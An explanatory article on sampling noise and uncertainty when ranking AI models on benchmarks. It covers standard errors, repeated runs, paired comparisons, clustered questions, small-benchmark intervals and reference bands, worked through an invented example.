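# Sampling noise and uncertainty in placing AI models on capability scales

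## What it means to place a model on a capability scale

A capability scale orders AI models by how well they do at some kind of work, such as answering science questions or writing software. Developers, government testing institutes and companies choosing a product all use such scales, nearly always to compare models. A score of 75% on a chemistry test means little to someone who does not know whether other models get 40% or 95%. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that scores have meaning only in relation to one another. So a useful statement about a new model usually gives its place among other models. Every such statement rests on measurements with some error, and the error is often as large as the differences between models that people want to measure.

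Placing a model on a capability scale starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A run is one complete pass of a model through the benchmark under fixed settings. The score is the share of questions the model gets right, in one run or averaged over several. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the set of questions an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a benchmark. The paper is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union that develops shared testing methods.

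A score also differs from the capability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people who use a model for mathematics care whether it can do mathematics, not how it does on one particular set of problems. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, compare a benchmark score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer. The height counts as a measurement of temperature only because physicists understand how mercury expands with heat, and researchers often lack that kind of understanding of AI benchmarks.

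A tester places a model, called the candidate, by comparing it with other models, called the reference set. The range of scores that represents the reference set is the reference band. The simplest band runs from the lowest reference score to the highest, but a tester can also calculate it, for example as an interval around the average.

The simplest placement is a rank, such as second of six. A rank omits the size of the gaps between models, so a lead of one question looks the same as a lead of fifty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the industry's habit of printing the best result in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is statistically significant. Placing the candidate above, within or below the band is a coarser and weaker claim than ranking it.

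Other placements use a scale that reaches beyond a single benchmark. A statistician can fit one number to each model from scores on many benchmarks, which places models on a common index even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. A time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimate the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, such as half the time. A lag is the number of months since the leading models were at the candidate's current level. The US government used a lag in its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. All three measures are calculated from scores on a limited set of questions or tasks, so noise in the scores carries over into them, where it is harder to see.

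Developers use such comparisons to make decisions. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and run, in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that it would not, because on most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to matching gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) lists only three leading open models for comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and says that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also gives comparison with a "safe reference model" a formal role in judging risk.

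### An invented example

Take a benchmark of 200 questions. A tester runs five reference models through it, once each, and then runs a candidate through it once.

| Model | Right answers (of 200) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 124 | 62% |
| Reference model B | 132 | 66% |
| Reference model C | 136 | 68% |
| Reference model D | 142 | 71% |
| Reference model E | 146 | 73% |
| Candidate | 150 | 75% |

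The five reference models' scores span a band from 62% to 73%. The candidate scored 75%, above the band, but it may not be more capable than all five.

The candidate leads E by two percentage points, which is four questions on this benchmark. If it had missed five more questions, it would have scored 72.5% and landed inside the band. Whether its lead is enough to place it above the band depends on how much the scores would change if the tester repeated the evaluation, and on what counts as repeating it.

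### Sampling noise and systematic error

People who design psychological tests treat an observed score as a true score plus an error, and Truong and Koyejo apply the same idea to AI. The true score is the average the test-taker would get over many hypothetical repetitions of the test. Sampling noise is the part of the error that changes by chance from one repetition to the next.

Some of this noise comes from the choice of questions. With a different 200 questions, equally good, the candidate would have done a little better or worse. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example where this is the only noise. One model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and each would give the same answers if asked again. The choice of questions alone gives the number of right answers a standard deviation of 5, so a two-question lead is not a reliable sign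 of a better model.

The rest of the noise comes from the answers. A language model generates text partly by chance, so it may get a question of middling difficulty right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but the International Network notes that some variation remains even at zero, for reasons such as the way a provider processes requests in batches. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

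The standard error is the typical size of the sampling noise in an estimate. For questions that a model gets either right or wrong, Miller gives the formula

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score and n the number of questions. For the candidate this is √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.031, or about 3.1 percentage points. If the tester could repeat the exercise with fresh questions of the same kind, the new score would typically fall about three points to one side or the other of the true score. Precision is expensive, because n sits under a square root: to halve the standard error, the tester needs four times as many questions, 800 in place of 200.

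Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, here from 69% to 81%. The 95% means that if a hundred testers each drew their own 200 questions and built an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true score. The method assumes that the questions are unrelated to one another, and it relies on the Central Limit Theorem, an approximation that improves as the number of questions grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars built on this approximation are usually too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, so a benchmark with 200 questions is near the limit of where the approximation is safe to use.

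The interval from 69% to 81% includes the scores of both D and E, but this does not by itself settle whether the candidate is above the band. E's score is also noisy, which makes the candidate's lead over E less certain. But all six models answered the same questions, and comparing two models question by question can be more precise than comparing their separate scores.

More questions and more runs reduce sampling noise but not systematic error, which remains when the tester repeats the measurement. Suppose that the candidate's training data happened to contain four of the 200 questions with their answers, and that the candidate would otherwise have missed all four. Those four questions account for its entire lead over E. Repeat runs would produce the same four correct answers, and the standard error would not reveal the leak.

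Leaked questions, which testers call contamination, push a score up, but other systematic errors can lower it. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another, so that the tester records a weakness the model does not have. This is a failure of elicitation, which means choosing prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. The International Network also warns of degraded serving, where the company or tester hosting a model runs a compressed or misconfigured version without anyone noticing. It advises testers to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, though this will not catch every fault. Seryakov, the former particle physicist who wrote *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, comes from a field that reports systematic and statistical uncertainty separately. He sees no universal remedy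 beyond taking the time to find and evaluate the hidden biases in a test's design.

Comparing models cancels some of these errors. If the answer key is wrong on three questions, all six models may lose roughly the same number of marks and stay in the same order. Errors that affect only some models are more dangerous for a placement, and both contamination and poor elicitation can cause them.

### What the questions and the reference models stand for

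Before calculating how uncertain a placement is, the tester has to decide whether the 200 questions are the whole target or a sample of a wider skill. The tester also has to decide whether the five reference models are of interest in themselves or as a sample of a kind of model.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for how the questions were selected. NIST tested its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks, and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a tester doesn't specify which accuracy they mean, the same pair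 of scores could reflect a real lead or a doubtful one.

The standard error of 3.1 points calculated above is for generalized accuracy. For the candidate's benchmark accuracy on these 200 questions, the standard error could be anywhere from zero to about 3.1 points. It is zero if the candidate gives the same answer to each question every time, and about 3.1 if it has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly. A single run cannot distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show whether the candidate would answer the same question correctly again.

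Wang accepts the narrow target when the particular questions are what matters, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions or a set of important unsolved problems. Most benchmarks are not like that, and most people who quote a score are making a claim about the underlying skill. That claim relies on an assumption about where the questions came from. Miller treats them as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population", but real benchmark authors write and select their questions, and nobody can list the population from which they supposedly came. The assumption does give generalization a clear meaning. If someone built a new benchmark with the same spread of difficulty, the Anthropic post argues, the original conclusions should generally hold on it.

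A claim about a band depends just as much on whether the reference models are the specific models of interest or examples of a larger group, though this choice gets less attention. OpenAI asked how gpt-oss-120b compared with what people could already download, so the natural references were particular existing models, and the uncertainty lay in their scores. But if the claim is that the candidate is "better than models of this generation", A to E are five examples of a larger group. A sixth model from that group might have scored 76%, and a band meant to represent the group has to allow for that.

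Some researchers treat their models as a random sample. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, does this and estimates how well a model's position would hold under different benchmarks and different scaffolds (the software wrapped around a model during a test). The estimate is a coefficient between 0, where positions do not carry over at all, and 1, where they carry over perfectly. With four benchmarks and four scaffolds, it was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which leaves most of the possible range open.

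Kearns worries, more basically, that the idea of a "population" of language models may itself be flawed. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The stock of models also changes far faster than human abilities do. And a model's size, which its developer chooses, strongly affects its performance on most tasks, so a tester who picks three small models and two large ones will get a different band from one who picks the reverse, even if every score is free of error. The wider reading is still possible, but a tester who wants it should state what kind of model the reference set represents and how its five models were chosen.

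The two choices are independent, and in the example the meaning of the 75% depends on both. On the narrowest reading, the tester wants to know whether the candidate would beat A to E again on the same 200 questions, and only chance in the answers could change the result. On the widest reading, the tester wants to know whether the candidate is better at this kind of work than models of its kind in general. The four-question lead then has to exceed what could arise from chance in the answers, in which questions were written and in which five models the tester picked.

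## Measuring the noise in one score and in the gap between two

The candidate's standard error of 3.1 points combines noise from the choice of questions and noise from the answers, and repeating the run reduces only the noise from the answers. A tester who wants to know whether ten runs are worth the money has to separate the two. Recent papers on the subject build on formulas that Miller brought into AI evaluation in 2024, but the statistics are older. Zhou, Wen and colleagues note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) that the same split is a textbook method and that test theorists have a whole framework built on it.

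### Splitting the variance of one score

If a model answered each question on a benchmark thousands of times, every question would have its own success rate. The model might get one question right every time, another never, and a third on 60% of attempts. V_between is the variance of these success rates across questions. It is largest when the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong.

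The answers vary too. On a question with a success rate of p, a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the 60% question and zero for a question that the model always or never gets right. The average of this variance over all questions is V_within.

If a tester runs N questions K times, the variance of the mean score is

V_between/N + V_within/(N × K),

and the standard error is the square root of that. More questions shrink both terms. More runs shrink only the second, because the tenth run uses the same questions as the first.

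If a model scores 70% on 200 questions, with V_between = 0.14 and V_within = 0.07, one run gives a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points. The 0.21 is the sum of V_between and V_within, which for right-or-wrong questions always equals p(1 − p), where p is now the overall score. Ten runs take ten times the computing but lower the standard error by only half a point, to 2.7, and no number of runs can lower it below √(0.14/200), or 2.6. Using the same computing as ten runs to ask 2,000 different questions once each would give a standard error of 1.0.

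The analysis so far concerns the model's skill on questions of this kind in general. If the tester cares only about these 200 questions, V_between drops out, and the standard error is 1.9 points for one run and 0.6 for ten. Repeating the runs therefore helps a lot if the claim is about these questions, but little if it is about the general skill.

Estimating the two variances takes at least two runs. For each question, the tester calculates the share of the K runs the model got right, multiplies it by one minus itself, and multiplies the result by K/(K − 1) to correct for the small number of runs. A question with three right answers in five runs gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.30. The average of these values over all questions estimates V_within. The variance of the shares across questions, minus V_within/K, estimates V_between.

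The formula assumes that luck on one answer is independent of luck on the next. But some causes affect a whole run, such as an overloaded server or a time limit that cuts off more answers on a slow day. If these shift a run's score with variance V_run, they add a third term, V_run/K, which more questions do not reduce. More runs reduce it only if the cause changes between runs. If server conditions move scores by about one point from day to day, averaging ten runs on ten different days reduces this to about 0.3 points. Averaging ten runs from one afternoon doesn't reduce it, because they all share the same shift.

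### How much a second run buys

Miller considers a benchmark on which success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. V_between is then 1/12 and V_within is 1/6, so randomness in the model's answers accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Real benchmarks can look different. In a study first posted in June 2026 and since revised and retitled, Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They ran each of two prompt versions five times per problem and sent all 15,840 results to the site's own judge. On about 80% of the problems, averaged over the models, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Results varied by chance between runs on few problems, so V_within was small.

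They summarise this with a ceiling, 1 + V_within/V_between, the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance. It is 3 on Miller's imaginary benchmark and 1.5 for the 70% model above. On the LeetCode problems, ceilings ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, and the median model's was 1.34. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the highest ceiling.

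Those percentages come from one benchmark at a single temperature, 0.3, which is lower than many testers use. More randomness in the answers, or more problems of medium difficulty, would raise the ceiling. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measuring the ceiling for each new evaluation instead of reusing theirs.

Pooling the runs in their data means counting 99 problems times five runs as 495 unrelated answers. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this gave an interval 8.6 points wide. That is about half the correct width for the model's skill on problems of this kind (18.2 points) and about twice the correct width for its score on these particular problems (4.1 points). With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate, and most models could have held any of several ranks.

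Money complicates the advice to prefer questions to runs, since a good new question can cost far more than another answer to an old one. If a new problem costs c_p and one answer costs c_g, the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget is

K = √((V_within × c_p)/(V_between × c_g)).

On the LeetCode figures, a second run becomes worthwhile once a problem costs somewhat more than 3.5 answers, and five runs would be the right number if a problem cost as much as 88 answers. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a pilot of two or three runs to estimate the variances, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. The pilot's estimates will be rough. When they estimated the ceiling from two runs on half the problems, they missed its value on the other half by about 0.25 on average. That error is large, because the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1, the value at which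 repeats achieve nothing.

### Agents vary more from run to run

Unlike the LeetCode models, which wrote a single program each time, an agent works through a task in many steps. It runs commands and reads the results before choosing the next step, so an early accident can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. The study combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Although nothing was changed between runs of the same combination, the best and worst of its ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points.

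The variance formula makes these results comparable with the LeetCode ones. The agent DeepSWE-preview, on its usual scaffold, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On 500 tasks, that implies a V_within of about 0.11, which is half of the total variance of a single run, compared with about a quarter for the median LeetCode model. Repeats could narrow this agent's confidence interval by up to 29%, twice the figure for the median LeetCode model. However, a standard deviation from ten runs is only a rough estimate, and for another agent, Devstral-2 on the simpler scaffold, the share is about a quarter, as it was for the median LeetCode model.

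Bjarnason and colleagues traced the variation through the agents' transcripts. Two runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) and then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. They expect longer tasks to magnify such differences, which is plausible, but they did not compare long tasks with short ones.

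A model's score on a single task can vary greatly from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, reports that one model scored zero on a task in one run and 0.679 in another, although the software started from an identical state each time. The average over a whole benchmark varies much less, because the random ups and downs on different tasks largely cancel out.

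Miller advises testers not to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. On a true-or-false benchmark with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a temperature of zero turns every success rate above 50% into 100% and every one below into 0%. V_within falls to zero, but V_between triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run stays the same, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it. The change can also shift the score. If the success rates had been spread evenly from a third to 100%, the true score would rise from 67% to 75%.

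The agents' results support his second point. DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so the tester would have measured something close to a different agent. Setting the temperature to zero also didn't remove the noise. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point at both settings, and for some of the other agents it was higher at zero.

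Miller offers one way to eliminate V_within. If a benchmark is multiple-choice and the model answers immediately, the tester can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This doesn't work for a model that reasons at length before answering, which rules out most current evaluations.

### Hardware, time limits and graders

The computing resources available to an agent affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, ranging from one that shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended allowance to one with no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a larger difference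 than chance would explain.

Up to about three times the recommended allowance, looser limits mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved, because most of the agents that crashed were not heading toward a solution anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while technical failures fell by only 1.6, since the agent could use methods that needed more memory than the stricter limits allowed. In a smaller experiment on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

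If the allowance varies haphazardly from run to run, the resulting noise belongs in V_run, and repeats will average it out. But if one model always gets the bigger machine, the difference is a systematic error that repeats don't reduce. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its servers were busier at some hours, but it did not measure the effect. It suggests running at several times and on several days, and being skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the setups match.

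The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted Anthropic's approach. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then picked limits that did not affect the results. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

Even automated grading adds noise. LeetCode's judge rejects programs that run too slowly, which happened in 7.3% of the runs that Zhou and colleagues analysed. The judge's speed varies, so it can accept a program once and reject the same program the next time. Zhou and colleagues therefore recorded some of the judge's randomness as randomness in the models.

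Free-text answers are harder to mark. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) turned a detective board game into a benchmark, *Watson & Holmes*, in which the model reads the evidence in stages and answers open questions. They built an automated grader, checked it against human assessors, and used it to place models among human players. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to roughly the top 5%. A placement like this reflects the grader's errors as well as the model's. If a grader marks the same answer differently each time, the inconsistency adds to V_within, and repeats will reduce it. But a grader that consistently prefers longer answers, for example, will make the same mistake in every run. Marking one set of answers twice would reveal inconsistency, but detecting a consistent bias would require comparison with another standard, such as human marks.

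### The gap between two models

If two scores are independent, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. For two models that both score about 70% on 200 questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.21/200 + 0.21/200), or 4.6 points. This is the right calculation when two developers publish scores on different sets of questions.

When both models answer the same questions, it overstates the noise. An unusually hard batch of questions pulls both scores down and leaves the gap roughly where it was. The full formula takes this into account:

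variance of the gap = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × covariance.

The covariance measures how much the two scores move together. The tester can avoid calculating it by using a paired comparison, which means subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error from the differences.

In the invented example, suppose the candidate and E got the same 129 questions right and the same 33 wrong. Of the other 38 questions, the candidate alone got 21 right and E alone got 17 right. The 162 questions on which they agreed contribute nothing to the gap and very little to its noise. The standard error of the gap is √((38/200 − 0.02²)/200), or 3.1 points, compared with 4.4 from the formula for independent scores. The candidate's 2-point lead is still less than one standard error.

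Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. In the 70% example, question difficulty contributes 0.14 to the variance of a model's answers and luck contributes 0.07. If the single-run answers of two such models have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance per question is half of 0.21, or 0.105. All of this covariance comes from question difficulty, because luck in one model's answers is independent of luck in the other's. Adding runs therefore averages out the luck but leaves the covariance unchanged. With many runs, the variance of the difference between the models on each question approaches 0.14 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.105 = 0.07, half of the 0.14 that each model has alone.

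| Runs of each model | Standard error of one score | Of the gap, different questions | Of the gap, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 4.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 2.9 points | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 3.8 points | 2.05 points |
| Unlimited | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |

Ten runs reduce the standard error of a single score by about 16% and that of the paired gap between two models by 37%. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition helps little with single scores, but this should not deter testers from repeating runs when they want to compare models.

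The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the gap with one run per model would be 3.8 points instead of 3.2. Miller expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models, because most models find roughly the same questions hard. A negative correlation would make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one, but this would require two models with opposite strengths.

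An outsider can do a paired comparison only with question-by-question results, which developers do not always publish. Miller asks them to report, for each pair of models, the gap with its standard error and the correlation. With the correlation and the two separate standard errors, a reader can work out the rest:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

### How many questions and how many runs

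Before an evaluation, the tester can calculate whether it has any chance of detecting the gap that matters. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the gap really exists, the test will find it four times out of five. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference on one question)/(gap)².

For true scores of 75% and 73% and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference on one question is 0.192. The gap is 0.02, so N = 7.85 × 0.192/0.0004, or about 3,800 questions. Without pairing, N would be about 7,500. N is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a 4-point gap needs a quarter as many questions.

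Solving the formula for the gap shows that one run of each model on the invented benchmark's 200 questions can reliably detect a gap of 8.7 points or more. If a third of each model's variance comes from its answers, as in the 70% example, ten runs of each lower this to 5.5 points. On the same assumption, ten runs of each model would reduce the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point gap from 3,800 to 1,500, but each model would have to produce 15,000 answers.

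In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he therefore suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. He assumes that each model's marks have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' marks have a correlation of 0.5, which makes the variance of the difference 1/12, but he mistakenly uses 1/9. Correcting this lowers the figure to about 730. However, the example also assumes no randomness in the answers, so a thousand questions is too few to detect a 3-point gap in most real evaluations.

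Anyone who cares only about performance on the benchmark's own questions needs far fewer questions, plus some repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on SWE-bench Verified, with the median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point gap takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run. But nine runs can show only which agent does better on these 500 tasks. With the variances of the 70% example, even unlimited runs on 500 tasks could not reliably detect a gap in the wider skill smaller than 3.3 points.

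Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, measured how many runs it takes for a whole ranking of models to settle. They ran models 80 times on each of four small sets of competition mathematics problems and treated the ranking from all 80 runs as correct. Then they resampled the runs to see how many it took for the ranking to match that one and stop changing. With 11 models, it took an average of 27 runs on one set and 44 on another. On AIME 2025, a set from an American school competition, the ranking often failed to settle within 80 runs. With 20 models, it did not settle on any of the four sets.

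The paper's title refers to a popular measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Rankings by pass@k took longer to settle than rankings by plain average score, needing 49 runs at best where the average needed 27, and 70 where it needed 44. Pass@k is still useful for describing what users can expect if they can try several times and recognise a correct result. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks on a first attempt and 52.9% within five, but only 15.5% on all five attempts.

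Hariri and colleagues also simulated two models with true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs each, the better model came out ahead 84% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence in the order took about 200 runs. Because the simulation kept the same 30 questions, the extra runs reduced only the noise from run-to-run variation in the models' answers. They could not establish which model would do better on 30 new questions.

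### Questions that come in groups

Everything so far assumes that the questions are unrelated. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may miss all of them, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones.

If the invented benchmark consisted of 40 passages with five questions each, and a model always got all five right or all five wrong, the tester would in effect have only 40 observations. At a score of 70%, the standard error would be 7.2 points instead of 3.2. Answers in the same group are usually less strongly correlated than this. With groups of m questions and a correlation of r between answers in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. A correlation of 0.25 in groups of five doubles the variance and raises the standard error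 to 4.6 points. Repeated runs of one question also form a group, so pooling them as if they were independent understates the standard error.

Miller's remedy, the clustered standard error, comes from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same group, the tester multiplies the two marks' distances from the average score. The tester then sums the products, counting each pair twice, divides by N², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If marks within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the variance rises. For a gap between two models, the tester applies the same calculation to the question-by-question differences.

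He calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary 0.44. On MGSM, which contains the same school mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the ordinary formula. Because many of MGSM's 2,500 questions are translations of one another, they gave only about as much precision as 700 unrelated ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error by only a tenth, so testers cannot judge the size of the correction from a benchmark's structure alone.

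### Small benchmarks

Expert questions are expensive to write, and many of the hardest benchmarks have well under 200. With so few questions, the ordinary formula can fail. A model that gets every question right on a 15-question mathematics paper has an estimated standard error of √(1 × 0/15), which is zero, as if the tester knew the model's true score exactly. For a score just below 100%, the interval can extend past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems when they calculated intervals for real models on a 15-question mathematics set and a 20-question test of tool use.

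To see how often the usual intervals miss, they simulated evaluations with known true scores. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which gave 80,000 simulated evaluations. They repeated this process five times. For each evaluation, they calculated intervals by several methods, then counted how often each method's interval contained the true score.

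With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results thousands of times, also fell short, because when a model answers all 15 questions correctly, every resample is all correct too.

Two methods held up. One is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It includes every true score that would make the observed one unsurprising, and it uses the amount of noise that would go with that true score. With p as the observed score and z = 1.96, its limits are

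(p + z²/(2N) ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²)))/(1 + z²/N).

For 15 right answers out of 15, it runs from 80% to 100%. The other is a Bayesian interval that treats all true scores from 0% to 100% as equally likely before updating on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one for a single score, and both take a few lines of code. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees its coverage but tends to be wider than necessary.

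The true scores in this test came from the same even spread that the Bayesian method assumes, so the method was bound to do well on average. In further simulations with other spreads, such as mostly strong or mostly weak models, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

The shortfall also depends on the score. The usual formula is least accurate near 0% and 100%, where the simulation included many models, and more accurate in the middle of the range. For the candidate's 150 right answers out of 200, the usual interval runs from 69.0% to 81.0% and the Wilson interval from 68.6% to 80.5%, a difference too small to affect anyone's conclusions. The choice of method matters much more for a dangerous-capability test on which a model solves none of 20 tasks.

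Noise is harder to estimate in the gap between two scores and in benchmarks with grouped questions. In the simulations of paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian method performed poorly on small benchmarks. The clustered standard error, which is meant for grouped questions, also failed on small benchmarks. The authors recommend a Bayesian model that includes the pairing or the grouping, and have published code for it. Where a tester has only the two total scores, they suggest simulating many plausible true scores for each model separately and looking at the spread of the differences. This ignores the pairing, so the interval is wider than necessary.

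Better intervals describe a small benchmark's uncertainty more accurately, but they cannot reduce it. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists 66 tasks for comparing the strongest current models, down from 74 in the previous version. At a score of 70%, one run on 66 tasks has a standard error of 5.6 points. With the variances and correlation of the 70% example, a tester comparing two models could reliably detect a gap of about 16 points or more by running each model once, and about 10 points or more by running each ten times.

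## Building a reference band from a few models

The candidate beat reference model E by two points, with a standard error of 3.1. Many placements instead compare the candidate with a group, claiming that it is stronger than existing models or no stronger than they are. For such a claim, the tester needs a reference band, and the same five scores can produce several bands. The candidate's 75% is above some of them and inside others.

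### Which band to draw

The band from the lowest score, 62%, to the highest, 73%, describes how the five models did and requires no assumptions. It is not a reliable range for models of this kind in general, because a sixth model could easily have scored outside it.

A common alternative builds the band from the mean and standard deviation. The five scores average 68%. Their differences from the mean are −6, −2, 0, 3 and 5 points, and the squares of these add up to 74. Dividing by four, one less than the number of models, gives a variance of 18.5 and a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations is a band from 60% to 76%. If scores follow a bell curve, and 68 and 4.3 are exactly the mean and standard deviation of the whole group, 95% of models fall inside this band. But both numbers are estimates from five models. Allowing for the errors in them, a sixth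 model would fall inside about 85% of the time.

A prediction interval makes that allowance. Its limits are

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of reference models. Under the square root, the 1 covers the new model's own distance from the mean and the 1/n covers the error in the mean. The multiplier t is larger than 1.96 because s is uncertain too, and for five models it is 2.78. The 95% prediction interval is 68 ± 13.1, or about 55% to 81%, and the candidate is well inside it.

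People sometimes confuse this with the confidence interval for the mean, which runs from 63% to 73%. That interval shows how precisely the tester knows the group's average, so it shrinks as the tester adds models. It doesn't work as a band for individual models, because with 500 reference models it would be less than a point wide and almost every model would fall outside it.

A tolerance interval, the most demanding of the usual choices, should contain a stated share of the whole group with a stated confidence. To be 95% confident of covering 95% of models like these five, the tester has to extend the band 5.08 standard deviations either side of the mean, from 46% to 90%. A band that wide rules out very little, but five models are too few to justify a narrower one with the same coverage and confidence.

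| Band | Limits | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 62% to 73% | The scores of these five models |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 63% to 73% | The average of the group they come from |
| Mean ± 1.96 standard deviations | 60% to 76% | The middle 95% of the group, if the estimates were exact |
| 95% prediction interval | 55% to 81% | The score of one more model from the group |
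| 95% tolerance interval, 95% confidence | 46% to 90% | Nearly all of the group |

Adding reference models would narrow the prediction interval at first. With ten models and the same mean and standard deviation, it would run from 58% to 78%. More than ten would help little, because the interval can't get narrower than about 60% to 76%. The remaining width reflects real differences between models of this kind, and a new model could fall anywhere in their range.

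All the bands in the table except the first rely on scores following a bell curve. In *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*, a paper on how to judge whether a patient's eye-test results are normal, Davis and Hamilton (2021) warn that physiological measurements seldom do. The Central Limit Theorem doesn't justify this assumption, because it applies to the centre of a distribution and the limits of a band are in the tails. Benchmark scores have the same problem. They cannot exceed 100% and may bunch up near the top, and five scores are too few to reveal the shape of the distribution.

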